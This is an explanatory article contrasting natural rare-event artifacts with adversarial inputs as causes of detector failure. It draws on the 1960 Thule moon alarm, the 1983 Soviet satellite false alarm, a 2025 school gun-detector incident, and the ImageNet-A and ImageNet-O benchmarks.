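# Natural rare-event artifacts and adversarial inputs as separate causes of catastrophic misclassification

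## Detectors, errors and two sources of failure

A detector is a system that decides whether something of interest is present, such as a tumour in an X-ray, a pistol in a camera frame or a missile launch in a satellite image. Many modern detectors are machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to tell "present" from "absent" instead of following an engineer's rules. They differ from other classifiers in that somebody acts on their output.

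Detectors fail for two reasons. One is a natural artifact, an unmodified and usually rare input that nobody planned. In 1983, for example, a Soviet early-warning system misidentified sunlight on high clouds as American missiles. The other is an adversarial input, which someone has chosen or altered to make the detector fail. Researchers have built separate tests and defences for the two, and it is unclear how much the work on one helps with the other.

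### From score to decision

A detector reduces its input to a score, a single number that tends to be higher when the target is present, and reports a detection if the score is at or above a threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use eye pressure to show why detectors make mistakes. In their illustration, pressure runs from 0 to 40 units in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in eyes with glaucoma, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. With the threshold at 30, a reading of 25 from an eye with glaucoma is a miss (the target is present but the detector reports nothing), and a reading of 35 from a healthy eye is a false alarm.

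Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. In a mammography example from the same article, doctors who act on any estimated cancer probability above 5 per cent find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2 per cent raises those figures to 95 and 50. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence, with less overlap between the two groups.

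The tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms is worse when the target is rare. If 100 women in 10,000 have cancer, the stricter threshold yields 80 correct detections and 1,980 false alarms, while the more lenient one yields 95 correct detections and 4,950 false alarms. False alarms also outnumbered real detections in 2024, when New York City tested weapon scanners at 20 subway stations. According to police figures reported by CBS News, 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives, twelve knives and no guns, or about ten false alarms for each knife.

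Swets and colleagues explain that the best threshold depends on how common the target is and how much harm each kind of error does. The threshold should be stricter when the target is rare and more lenient when a miss is especially harmful, so these considerations conflict for detectors of rare and deadly things. Such detectors can also cause alarm fatigue, in which operators who hear too many false alarms stop attending to the real ones, as Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

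### When an error is catastrophic

The harm from an error depends on what people or machines do with the output and whether anyone has time to catch the mistake. In October 2025, a gun detector made by Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old in Baltimore County who, by his own account, had an empty crisp packet in his pocket. The school's safety team reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal missed the cancellation and contacted the school's resource officer. Armed police then arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the boy, as BBC News reported in *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*. Nobody was hurt, though someone easily could have been.

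Nine months earlier, Omnilert's software had raised no alarm when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a classmate and then himself. The school district said the shooter was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). The company disputes this and told WPLN News that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, that the only such camera in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room, and that the same camera later alerted on police officers' guns. A student the gunman wounded has sued. Neither the district nor the company blames an attempt to fool the software.

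### The error set and two probabilities

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, call the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong its error set, E. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each), so it can be treated as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. E is the region of that space where the classifier's answer is wrong. For a detector, E consists of misses and false alarms. Lowering the detection threshold removes some misses from E but adds new false alarms.

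E includes only inputs that reach the detector. If the pistol at Antioch was in the frame but too distant to recognise, that frame belonged to E. If the camera pointed elsewhere, "no gun" was the correct output for that image, and the fault lay in the choice of cameras.

Two probabilities describe how E matters in practice:

- P(x ∈ E), the probability that an input x drawn from the world falls in the error set. This measures exposure to accidents.
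- P(d(x, E) ≤ ε), the probability that an input drawn from the world lies within distance ε of the error set. This measures exposure to an attacker who can move an input by up to ε.

Ford and colleagues express both as success rates rather than failure rates. "Corruption robustness" is the chance that a randomly corrupted image is classified correctly, and "adversarial robustness" is the chance that a clean image has no misclassified input within ε of it. The same formula for accidents applies whether the inputs are noisy test images or a year of camera footage.

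For the same stream of inputs, the attack probability is never smaller than the error probability, because an input already in E is at distance zero from it. Beyond that, the definitions leave the relationship between the two largely open. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Detector A errs on ten slivers, each 0.0001 wide, centred at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It gets one input in a thousand wrong, but every input is within 0.05 of an error, so an attacker with ε = 0.05 can always succeed. Detector B errs on everything above 0.9. It gets one input in ten wrong, a hundred times as many as A, but the same attacker can reach an error from only 15 inputs in a hundred.

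Researchers have trained a model similar to detector A. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, cite a model trained on an artificial high-dimensional dataset that erred on fewer than one in a hundred million test inputs. An adversary could still find its errors reliably.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

A norm defines the distance between two images by turning the change from one to the other into a single number for its size. Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One attacker shifts every pixel by 0.03, some up and some down. Another brightens one pixel by 0.06 and leaves the other three unchanged.

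| Norm | What it measures | All four pixels by 0.03 | One pixel by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any pixel | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| ℓ2 | straight-line distance (root of the summed squares) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ℓ0 | number of pixels changed (a norm only loosely speaking) | 4 | 1 |

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an analyst assumes an attacker will make, measured in a stated norm. A common budget for colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 0.031, equal to eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. The spread-out change in the example falls within this budget and the concentrated one exceeds it, though the two are equal in ℓ2, so a budget is meaningless without its norm.

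Norms also poorly reflect what people can see. If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This shift is the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm, yet a person would hardly notice it. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to argue that a small limit on the norm excludes many changes that are just as hard to see as those it allows.

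Gilmer and colleagues also make a more basic complaint about threat models, which state what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Most research on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to work under such a limit and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture visibly because viewers will not mind. A malware author needs a program that works, whatever it resembles. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face-recognition camera. Some attackers have the model's internals ("white box"), while others can only submit inputs and look at the answers ("black box"). The attacker limited to small changes is best understood as a laboratory simplification, convenient because researchers can measure it. NIST,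 the US standards institute, has since set out an official vocabulary for the subject in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025).

### Accidents have a frequency

Computer security researchers distinguished accidents from attacks long before image classifiers became a concern. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham examined cryptographic protocols, the short message exchanges that machines use to identify users and authorise payments. Engineers ordinarily program "Murphy's computer", on which anything that can go wrong eventually will. A network under an opponent's control is worse, because its answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

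In one of their cases, a large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not tie it to the account number. A criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. He then taught the trick to others. Random wear on a strip would almost never replace one valid account number with another and leave everything else intact, so testing with worn cards would almost certainly not have exposed the flaw. Careful reading of a design can also miss flaws. Experts took twelve years to notice a disastrous flaw in one published protocol, and seventeen to find one in a protocol that Needham had helped to design.

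Glare, fog and crisp packets do not react to a detector, so the errors they cause occur at a rate that an engineer can in principle measure. The engineer can count how many frames in a million fall in E and expect a similar count next month if conditions stay the same. A natural distribution shift, such as the camera moving to a new building or winter arriving, can make the old count worthless, but the shift is not directed at the detector's weak points.

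An attacker searches for inputs in E. After finding one, the attacker can reuse it, share it, and look for another once the defender has fixed the first. An error that would occur by chance once in a hundred million frames then happens as often as the attacker wants.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that it matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, that method produces a fixed stream of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them, much as with fog. If the defender moves first, the attacker can fit the method to the finished model, and the defender has no fixed stream to learn from. Several proposed detectors for adversarial inputs failed in this way once attackers took them into account.

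Natural artifacts and adversarial inputs differ in their cause, but the inputs themselves can be identical. Wind or a vandal can knock over a stop sign, and an approaching car receives the same image either way. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until one is misclassified. Anyone who notices a natural artifact could use it in an attack.

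In their 2021 survey of safety problems, Hendrycks and colleagues place rare events and adversarial inputs in separate research programmes. Their examples of rare events are stop signs that a driver should ignore: one on a shirt, one on the side of a bus, and one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Their examples of adversarial inputs are those crafted to get past intruder alarms and malware filters. The separation seems right for practical purposes, because engineers find the first kind of error by collecting more real-world data and the second by hiring people to attack the system.

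### A misleading name

A "natural adversarial example" is a natural artifact that researchers deliberately looked for, with no attacker involved. The term comes from *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), a different group with the same lead author. They collected real, unaltered photographs and discarded those that a standard classifier got right. They called this selection "adversarial filtration" and applied the same adjective to the remaining images, which became the test set ImageNet-A. The paper quotes the usual definition of an adversarial example, an input "that an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake, but its own photographs do not meet that definition.

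The term "adversarial example" is also ambiguous. Gilmer and colleagues use it for any input an attacker supplies, however different from normal data, while Ford and colleagues use it for any misclassified input close to a clean image, whether or not an attacker exists.

### Does protection carry over?

A detector hardened against attack may also cope better with rare natural inputs. Anderson and Needham thought that lessons from "Satan's computer", which an adversary controls, might help with "Murphy's computer", which fails by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise suggest that a system built for adversarial worst cases may gain robustness to randomly occurring ones. This is doubtful where hardening relies on a perturbation budget, which protects only inputs close to ordinary ones. A stop sign printed on a shirt is far from an ordinary stop sign in any norm. Hardening may also make a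 detector less accurate on ordinary inputs, since many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed in 2018 increased the number of errors on unaltered test images.

Conversely, a detector with fewer natural errors might give an attacker less to find. Most of that paper's authors thought that a model that errs over more of the input space should be easier to attack. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed in a separate section. He argued that security usually depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, rather than on their volume. His example was a simple attack that defeats most undefended models even though its successful inputs occupy zero volume.

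Goodfellow proposed weighting the two kinds of error by how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers supplied at least 7.1 per cent of the inputs. That figure is based on a single ten-step attack within a single budget. Using it also requires forecasting how often people will attack, which is much harder than forecasting fog because a weakness attracts more attackers once it becomes known.

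## Natural artifacts that imitate a real signal

A detector usually measures its target indirectly. An early-warning radar measures echoes, a warning satellite measures infrared light, and a gun-detection camera records brightness and colour. Engineers choose these measurements because missiles and guns reliably produce certain patterns in them. A false alarm occurs when something harmless produces the same pattern.

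The strength of a reading as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading when the target is present divided by its probability when the target is absent. Engineers can estimate the first probability from test launches or staged scenes with guns. The second depends on everything else that could produce the reading, including things nobody thought to list.

### The moon over Thule, October 1960

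The US Air Force built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first station, near Thule in Greenland, began operating at the end of September 1960. As Ray explains in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force study, each of the station's search radars sent out two fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A computer used the position, course and speed of anything crossing the beams to estimate its trajectory and where it would land.

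On 5 October the moon rose into the radar's fans. A radar's computer calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, which is about three hundredths of a second at the system's estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles. Echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, and by then the radar had sent out many more pulses. Because the pulses are identical, the timing of a single echo doesn't show which pulse produced it, so an echo from the moon can be mistaken for one from something much closer. These echoes were also strong and came from the part of the sky where missiles would appear.

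Echoes from the moon set off an alarm at the Thule station at level five, then the highest. In 1957 the Air Force had required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but nobody seems to have thought of the moon, as Wright notes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The station also lacked a tracking radar, which could have followed a single suspicious object. Planners had wanted one partly to reduce false alarms, but budget limits removed it from the first phase, and construction at Thule began only in the month of the alarm.

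Staff at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. Ray reports that the object crossed the lower fan and took another 20 minutes to reach the upper one, far too slow for a missile whose whole flight would last 33 to 46 minutes. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a declassified study by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues for the Defense Department, also reports that there were no predicted impact points but mentions echoes in only one fan.

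Popular accounts are more dramatic and contradict one another. Wright repeats a claim that the warning came with 99.9 per cent certainty, a figure found in neither official account. He also notes that some versions describe calm and others panic. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report in the CIA's files, gives the number of apparent missiles as one, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens. The number is more than a hundred in a television reconstruction that Time reviewed, and nearly 1,000 in Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*. The last account also puts the duty officer inside Cheyenne Mountain, though NORAD's command post was still in a building at Ent Air Force Base. The official histories are more reliable, even if the military had reason to prefer a calm story.

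Engineers then added a filter that kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. Ray describes the fix as permanent.

### Sunlight over Montana, September 1983

In 1983 the Soviet Union's border radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of an attack. Its new satellites might extend this to 30 minutes by detecting the infrared glow of rocket exhaust at launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what happened when one of these satellites, Cosmos 1382, reported American launches shortly after midnight on 26 September that year.

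The satellite was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle. Its designers had chosen that angle to suppress sunlight, because infrared light that skims the Earth passes through a lot of air, which absorbs much of it before it reaches the sensor.

That night, a line from the satellite to Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have continued almost straight to the sun. Any clouds high above the base would have had little air above them to absorb the light. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but with the sun, missile field and satellite lined up near the equinox, they could act as mirrors and send a concentrated beam to the sensor. The system would then have registered a bright infrared source above a missile field, much like a launch. The viewing angle, which normally reduced the sun's glare, had greatly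 increased it. The system reported one launch and then four more, apparently as different clouds reflected the sunlight.

Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a "guess", although many retellings treat it as established fact. The geometry supports it. So does the fact that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the eastern Atlantic as a backup the following year. With two very different viewing angles, at least one would be free of reflections at any moment. Engineers also changed the system's hardware and software to filter out such events.

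Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked the satellite warnings, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today. The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, since the radars could detect missiles only several minutes after launch.

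It is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that the Soviet arsenal included thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice. Petrov, however, had no authority to launch them. His bunker validated warnings and forwarded them to the main warning centre, and Forden and colleagues think the system may have alerted the General Staff automatically. The evidence therefore doesn't support the common claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war.

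### A hand in Baltimore County, October 2025

At Kenwood High School in Maryland, an alert from software that searches camera frames for people and the objects around them led armed police to handcuff a 16-year-old student. Maryland's inspector general for education later examined the case. A person holding a pistol could look much like the student did in the image. The Baltimore Banner reported that it showed him holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle.

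People still disagree about what triggered the alert. The software's maker, Omnilert, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the crisp packet and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector general concluded that the position, angle and movement of the hand, not the packet, caused the alert. ABC17 News reported that the student recalled holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out". Rerunning the software on the same frames with the packet edited out would help settle the disagreement.

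The student's grandfather believes racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias, arguing that the software considers moving objects and ignores race and gender. This argument is incomplete because a detector can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. Testing for that would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have involved the police if the students had been white, which no test of the software can determine.

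Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timing of the review and the police response:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Three safety officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

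The software had sent the alert to fifteen people. The principal opened it from a text message and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

The district retrained its administrators and told them to take concerns directly to its safety office. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. These measures affect how people communicate and respond to alerts but don't change the software, which could flag the same hand again.

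### What carries over to neural networks

Engineers wrote the decision rules for the radar system at Thule and the Soviet satellite system, so neither was a neural network. But like the gun detector, both treated a sign of the target as the target, and both were exposed to a situation their designers had not prepared them for.

The difference matters most for repairs. At Thule, engineers could identify the moon as the cause, follow its echoes through the system and exclude them. A neural network's rule is spread over a very large number of learned values, none of which is labelled "object held near the hip". Developers can add similar images to the training data, but this may change how the network classifies other images, including images of real guns held the same way.

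### Why most alarms about a rare event are false

As with mammograms, false alarms can outnumber genuine ones even when the detector is extremely accurate. Suppose a warning system makes one decision a minute and has a 1 in 10 million chance of a false alarm each time. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so the system produces about 0.053 false alarms a year, or one every 19 years. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. It then produces 0.00099 genuine alarms a year. The share of alarms that are genuine is

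0.00099 / (0.00099 + 0.053) ≈ 0.018,

or about 2 per cent. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about 1 in 530 million per decision, and demonstrating so low a rate is a difficult statistical problem in itself.

The number of decisions matters as much as the error rate. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's schools. If each produced one decision a minute with the same 1 in 10 million error rate, the district would receive about 500 false alarms a year. In reality, staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police. (The rest were not necessarily all false, since a gun detector can also flag an officer's weapon.)

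The share of alarms that are genuine also depends on how likely an attack is at the time. If the chance of an attack during a crisis were one in ten per year, about 65 per cent of alarms from the same system would be genuine. Officers are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously when tensions are high, as they were in September 1983. But sunlight reflects from clouds just as often in a crisis, and officers can only estimate the chance of an attack. If they overestimate it, they will trust a false alarm too much.

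### Why repeated readings add little

Waiting to see whether a doubtful alarm recurs works well if errors are independent. In the example above, a second independent alarm would make an attack almost certain, because two false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely.

Repeated false signals from a natural artifact are rarely independent, because the cause persists. The moon, for example, stayed in the sky. The conditions that lit one cloud over Montana could also light nearby clouds, so Petrov's five reported launches were probably closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Glare or fog can spoil every frame from a car's camera for minutes.

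Suppose an artifact that has caused one false alarm causes another at the next reading 90 per cent of the time, while a real attack causes a repeat alarm 99 per cent of the time. Each further alarm is then only 1.1 times as likely under an attack as under an artifact, and four of them raise the probability of an attack from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent. Now suppose operators consult a much cruder sensor of a different kind, which detects 90 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the artifact.

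| Evidence | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 1.8% |
| Four more alarms, if errors are independent | almost 100% |
| Four more alarms, if the artifact persists | 2.7% |
| One alarm, and the crude sensor agrees | 63% |
| One alarm, but the crude sensor reports nothing | 0.2% |

The crude sensor is far more informative than four more readings from the excellent one.

Artifacts can also affect several sites at once. After the moon incident, vehicles and test equipment near the BMEWS radars caused false alarms. These appeared in only one fan, and Ray writes that NORAD staff did not overreact to them. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at a second station in Clear, Alaska. Both stations had detected real objects, but their agreement could not establish that the objects were missiles. Engineers call this a common-cause failure,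 in which one condition makes several supposedly independent components fail together. A modification installed in July 1961 stopped satellites from causing false alarms.

The radar site at Clear could not have helped on the night of the moon alarm because, according to NORAD, it had no detection capability until June 1961. Even if it had been working, its radars would have been vulnerable to the same mistake. Baltimore County's cameras share this weakness because they all feed the same software. Two cameras watching the student from similar angles might both have raised an alert.

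### What made the checks useful

A second check is useful if whatever caused the first alarm is unlikely to affect it too. For example, moonlight does not register as rocket exhaust on an infrared satellite, and a shining cloud does not register as a missile on radar. Wainstein and colleagues list such corroboration among the main attractions of the American infrared satellites, which first entered service in 1971. During a false alarm in 1979, officers consulted those satellites and found no sign of a launch. *False alarm, nuclear danger* calls such reassurance the satellites' most important function up to 2000.

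The check can sometimes use the same kind of hardware. The Soviet Union's backup satellite viewed from a different angle, so the sun could not produce the same reflection in both satellites. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show two attacking missiles, then none, then 200. Officers checked the raw sensor data, which had not passed through the chip, and found no launches, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts.

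At Thule, the check was weaker because the impact prediction used the same radar data as the alarm. It still helped because it tested whether the object was heading for a place on Earth, as a missile must be and the moon was not. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles also tested plausibility, but it was riskier. It would have failed in a small attack, and it would have been less reassuring if sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused fifty false detections.

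In Baltimore County, the human reviewers used the same camera evidence as the software, but they could also use their knowledge of how people hold things. They reached the right answer within two minutes. This kind of review must also control what happens next, but here the principal could contact the police without it.

### The cost of lowering sensitivity

Operators can also reduce false alarms by making a detector less sensitive, but it then misses more real threats. Suppose a stricter threshold in the warning example cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1 in a billion per decision and lowers the detection rate from 99 to 70 per cent. About 57 per cent of alarms would then be genuine, up from 2 per cent, but the system would miss 30 attacks in every 100 instead of one. In a school, a stricter threshold might prevent a false alarm over a student's crisp packet but miss a student whose hand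 covers most of a pistol.

The moon filter avoided most of this drawback because it targeted a known cause. Engineers removed the moon's echoes without requiring missiles to produce stronger ones. But engineers can build such a filter only after someone has identified the artifact, and it does not remove other artifacts. The moon filter, for example, did not prevent the satellite alarms a few months later.

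These repairs did not protect the radars against deliberate jamming by an enemy. After tests in the summer of 1961, the Air Defense Command asked for ten more modifications to counter jamming, at an estimated cost of more than $40 million. Ray records that three quick fixes were in place by May 1962, but that the Air Force did not expect the permanent ones until 1966.

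## Tests built from rare natural images

Engineers filtered out the moon's echoes only after the echoes had set off an alarm. Researchers have since tried to find inputs that models get wrong in advance, by searching large collections of photographs and driving recordings. They publish these inputs as benchmarks, fixed test sets on which anyone can score a model. The benchmarks have exposed many kinds of natural artifact, but their scores are easy to misread.

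### How ImageNet-A was made

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to train and compare image classifiers. Its standard version has 1,000 classes. Most of its test images are clear close-ups, so a classifier can score well by relying on a spurious feature, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. For example, a classifier may identify cows by the green pasture behind them and fail on a cow in a car park.

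Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from photographs on which such shortcuts fail. They chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes so that any mistake would be glaring, like confusing a Persian cat with a candle, rather than a mix-up between similar classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They then downloaded photographs that users had labelled with these classes on sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, which collects wildlife pictures.

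Next they ran ten crops of each photograph through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. They kept a photograph only if both models got every crop wrong and gave the correct class no more than 15 per cent confidence.

Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were very common among the survivors, so the researchers kept at most 15 examples of each. Graduate students who had memorised the classes then reviewed the shortlist and kept clear photographs that showed only one class. The numbers for dragonflies show how much each step removed:

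| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Filter with ResNet-50 | 8,925 |
| Cap repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Select by hand | 80 |

No confusion appears more than 15 times, so the 1,452 shortlisted photographs must include at least 97 different confusions. The students could have selected hundreds more dragonflies with more time. About one downloaded photograph in a thousand reached the final set, but that fraction depends on the cap and how long the students were willing to search, as well as on the classifier's weaknesses.

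The finished ImageNet-A set has 7,500 images. Its makers estimate that they classify about 90 per cent of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually do at least as well on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. But on ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17 per cent, and DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored 2.16 per cent. Random guessing would score 0.5 per cent.

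DenseNet-121 was not used to filter the photographs, yet it misclassified almost all of them. It would therefore have been a poor check on the first network. This looks like a common-cause failure, and the likely cause is that both networks were trained on the same images.

### What the models got wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found several recurring kinds of error. Many errors came from backgrounds and accompanying objects, because classifiers associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Others came from colour and texture. In one case, a classifier labelled a picture a banana with high confidence, but classified it correctly once the researchers changed its colours. Classifiers also applied some labels too broadly, labelling thin radiating lines as a harvestman (a long-legged relative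 of spiders) and circles as a tricycle.

Classifiers made less consistent errors on a swimming alligator, identifying it as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. Such inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but it was absent at Thule, where the moon's echoes were steady.

### Objects from unknown classes

Every photograph in ImageNet-A shows an object from one of the classifier's classes. Real detectors also encounter things outside their classes, as the Thule radar did when it detected the moon. One defence is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data.

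Hendrycks and colleagues made a second test set, ImageNet-O, to measure this. They started with ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection, and removed the 1,000 standard classes. They then kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the standard classes, and selected 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not a standard class but looks somewhat like the standard class triceratops.

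The simplest way to detect unfamiliar images is to flag those on which the classifier has low confidence. The researchers mixed ImageNet-O with ordinary images and measured how well confidence separated the two. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines, across all thresholds, the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar (precision) and the share of unfamiliar images that are flagged (recall). A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, and a random one scores 16.67 per cent because one image in six is unfamiliar.

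ResNet-50 scored 16.2 per cent, slightly worse than chance, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected images on which a ResNet-50 was confident. But the best of the other models they tested reached only 24.8 per cent, and three alternative methods of flagging unfamiliar images brought no substantial improvement. Training on ImageNet-22K would make the test trivial, because the training data would then include the "unknown" classes.

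### Early attempts to raise the scores

The same paper tested several ways of improving accuracy on ImageNet-A. One was data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the original images. The methods included AugMix, which blends several altered versions of a photograph, and CutMix, which pastes part of one photograph into another. The paper also tested more training data and different architectures, the designs that determine how a network processes an image.

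| Model or change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no change | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 with ten times more labelled data | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50, with redesigned building blocks | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152, deeper and redesigned | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

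Adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy, to 1.68 per cent. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, which greatly helps models classify images with artificial blur and noise, raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

The researchers concluded that architecture was the most promising route. The evidence for this was weaker than it looks in the table, because DeiT was also trained with Mixup, an augmentation method that had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than four points.

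In another experiment, a ResNet-50 trained on 80 per cent of ImageNet-A stayed below 2 per cent accuracy on the rest. Developers commonly add the images a detector gets wrong to its training data. Here, training on about 6,000 such images did not help the network classify the other 1,500, although a larger network might have learned more from them.

### What newer models score

Scores rose quickly once developers combined larger models with far more data. By 2021 a very large network trained on extra images had reached 83.7 per cent. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports what appears to be the highest published score so far, 92.6 per cent for a model called PEcore G, and gives 90.5 per cent for SigLIP 2, a rival model.

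Both models learned mainly by matching images to text from the web. They classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best, without further training on ImageNet. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a model that learned from images alone and still scored well. With a simple classifier trained on ImageNet, it reached 86.9 per cent on ImageNet-A, against 89.0 for PEcore and 84.6 for SigLIP 2 in the same set-up.

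PEcore G does better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet, where it scores 85.4 per cent. On ordinary ImageNet the model must choose among 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, while ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, which are easy to tell apart. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the unusual photographs have become easier than the usual ones.

Smaller models remain much weaker on ImageNet-A. The smallest version of PEcore scores 78.4 per cent on ordinary ImageNet, seven points below the largest, but only 62.4 per cent on ImageNet-A, 30 points below. Part of this gap may come from image resolution, since the small model takes images with half as many pixels in each direction. Either way, someone who compared the two only on ordinary images would underestimate how much worse the smaller one is on unusual images.

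Some of the test photographs, which came from public websites, may also have been in the training data of models trained on the web. This probably doesn't explain most of the improvement, because PEcore G also scores 88.2 per cent on ObjectNet, a separate test for which people were paid to photograph household objects against varied backgrounds and from odd angles. But ObjectNet is public too, so its images may also have been in the training data.

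### The bend at ResNet-50

Using ResNet-50 as the filter distorted comparisons between models. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scores 1.77 per cent on ImageNet-A, and ResNet-18 scores 1.15 per cent. ResNet-50 is far better than either on ordinary images, yet it scores only 2.17 per cent. ResNet-101 scores 4.72 per cent, ResNet-152 scores 6.05 per cent, and later designs score much higher. A graph of ImageNet-A accuracy against accuracy on ordinary images is almost flat up to about ResNet-50 and then rises sharply.

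A simplified model explains the bend. Suppose every photograph has a fixed difficulty, and each model gets all photographs right up to some level of difficulty and all harder ones wrong. Let r be the share of unfiltered photographs that the filtering model gets right, and a the share that another model gets right. On the photographs that survive the filter, the second model's accuracy is

max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r)).

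If r is 90 per cent, every model with an accuracy of 90 per cent or less on ordinary photographs scores zero on the filtered set. A model at 92 per cent scores 20 per cent and one at 95 per cent scores 50 per cent, so a three-point difference on ordinary photographs becomes a 30-point difference on the filtered set.

This matters for effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. If an analyst based the prediction on models weaker than ResNet-50, they would expect almost no improvement from better models. Every stronger model would then seem unusually robust, even though some of its gain comes from how the researchers chose the images.

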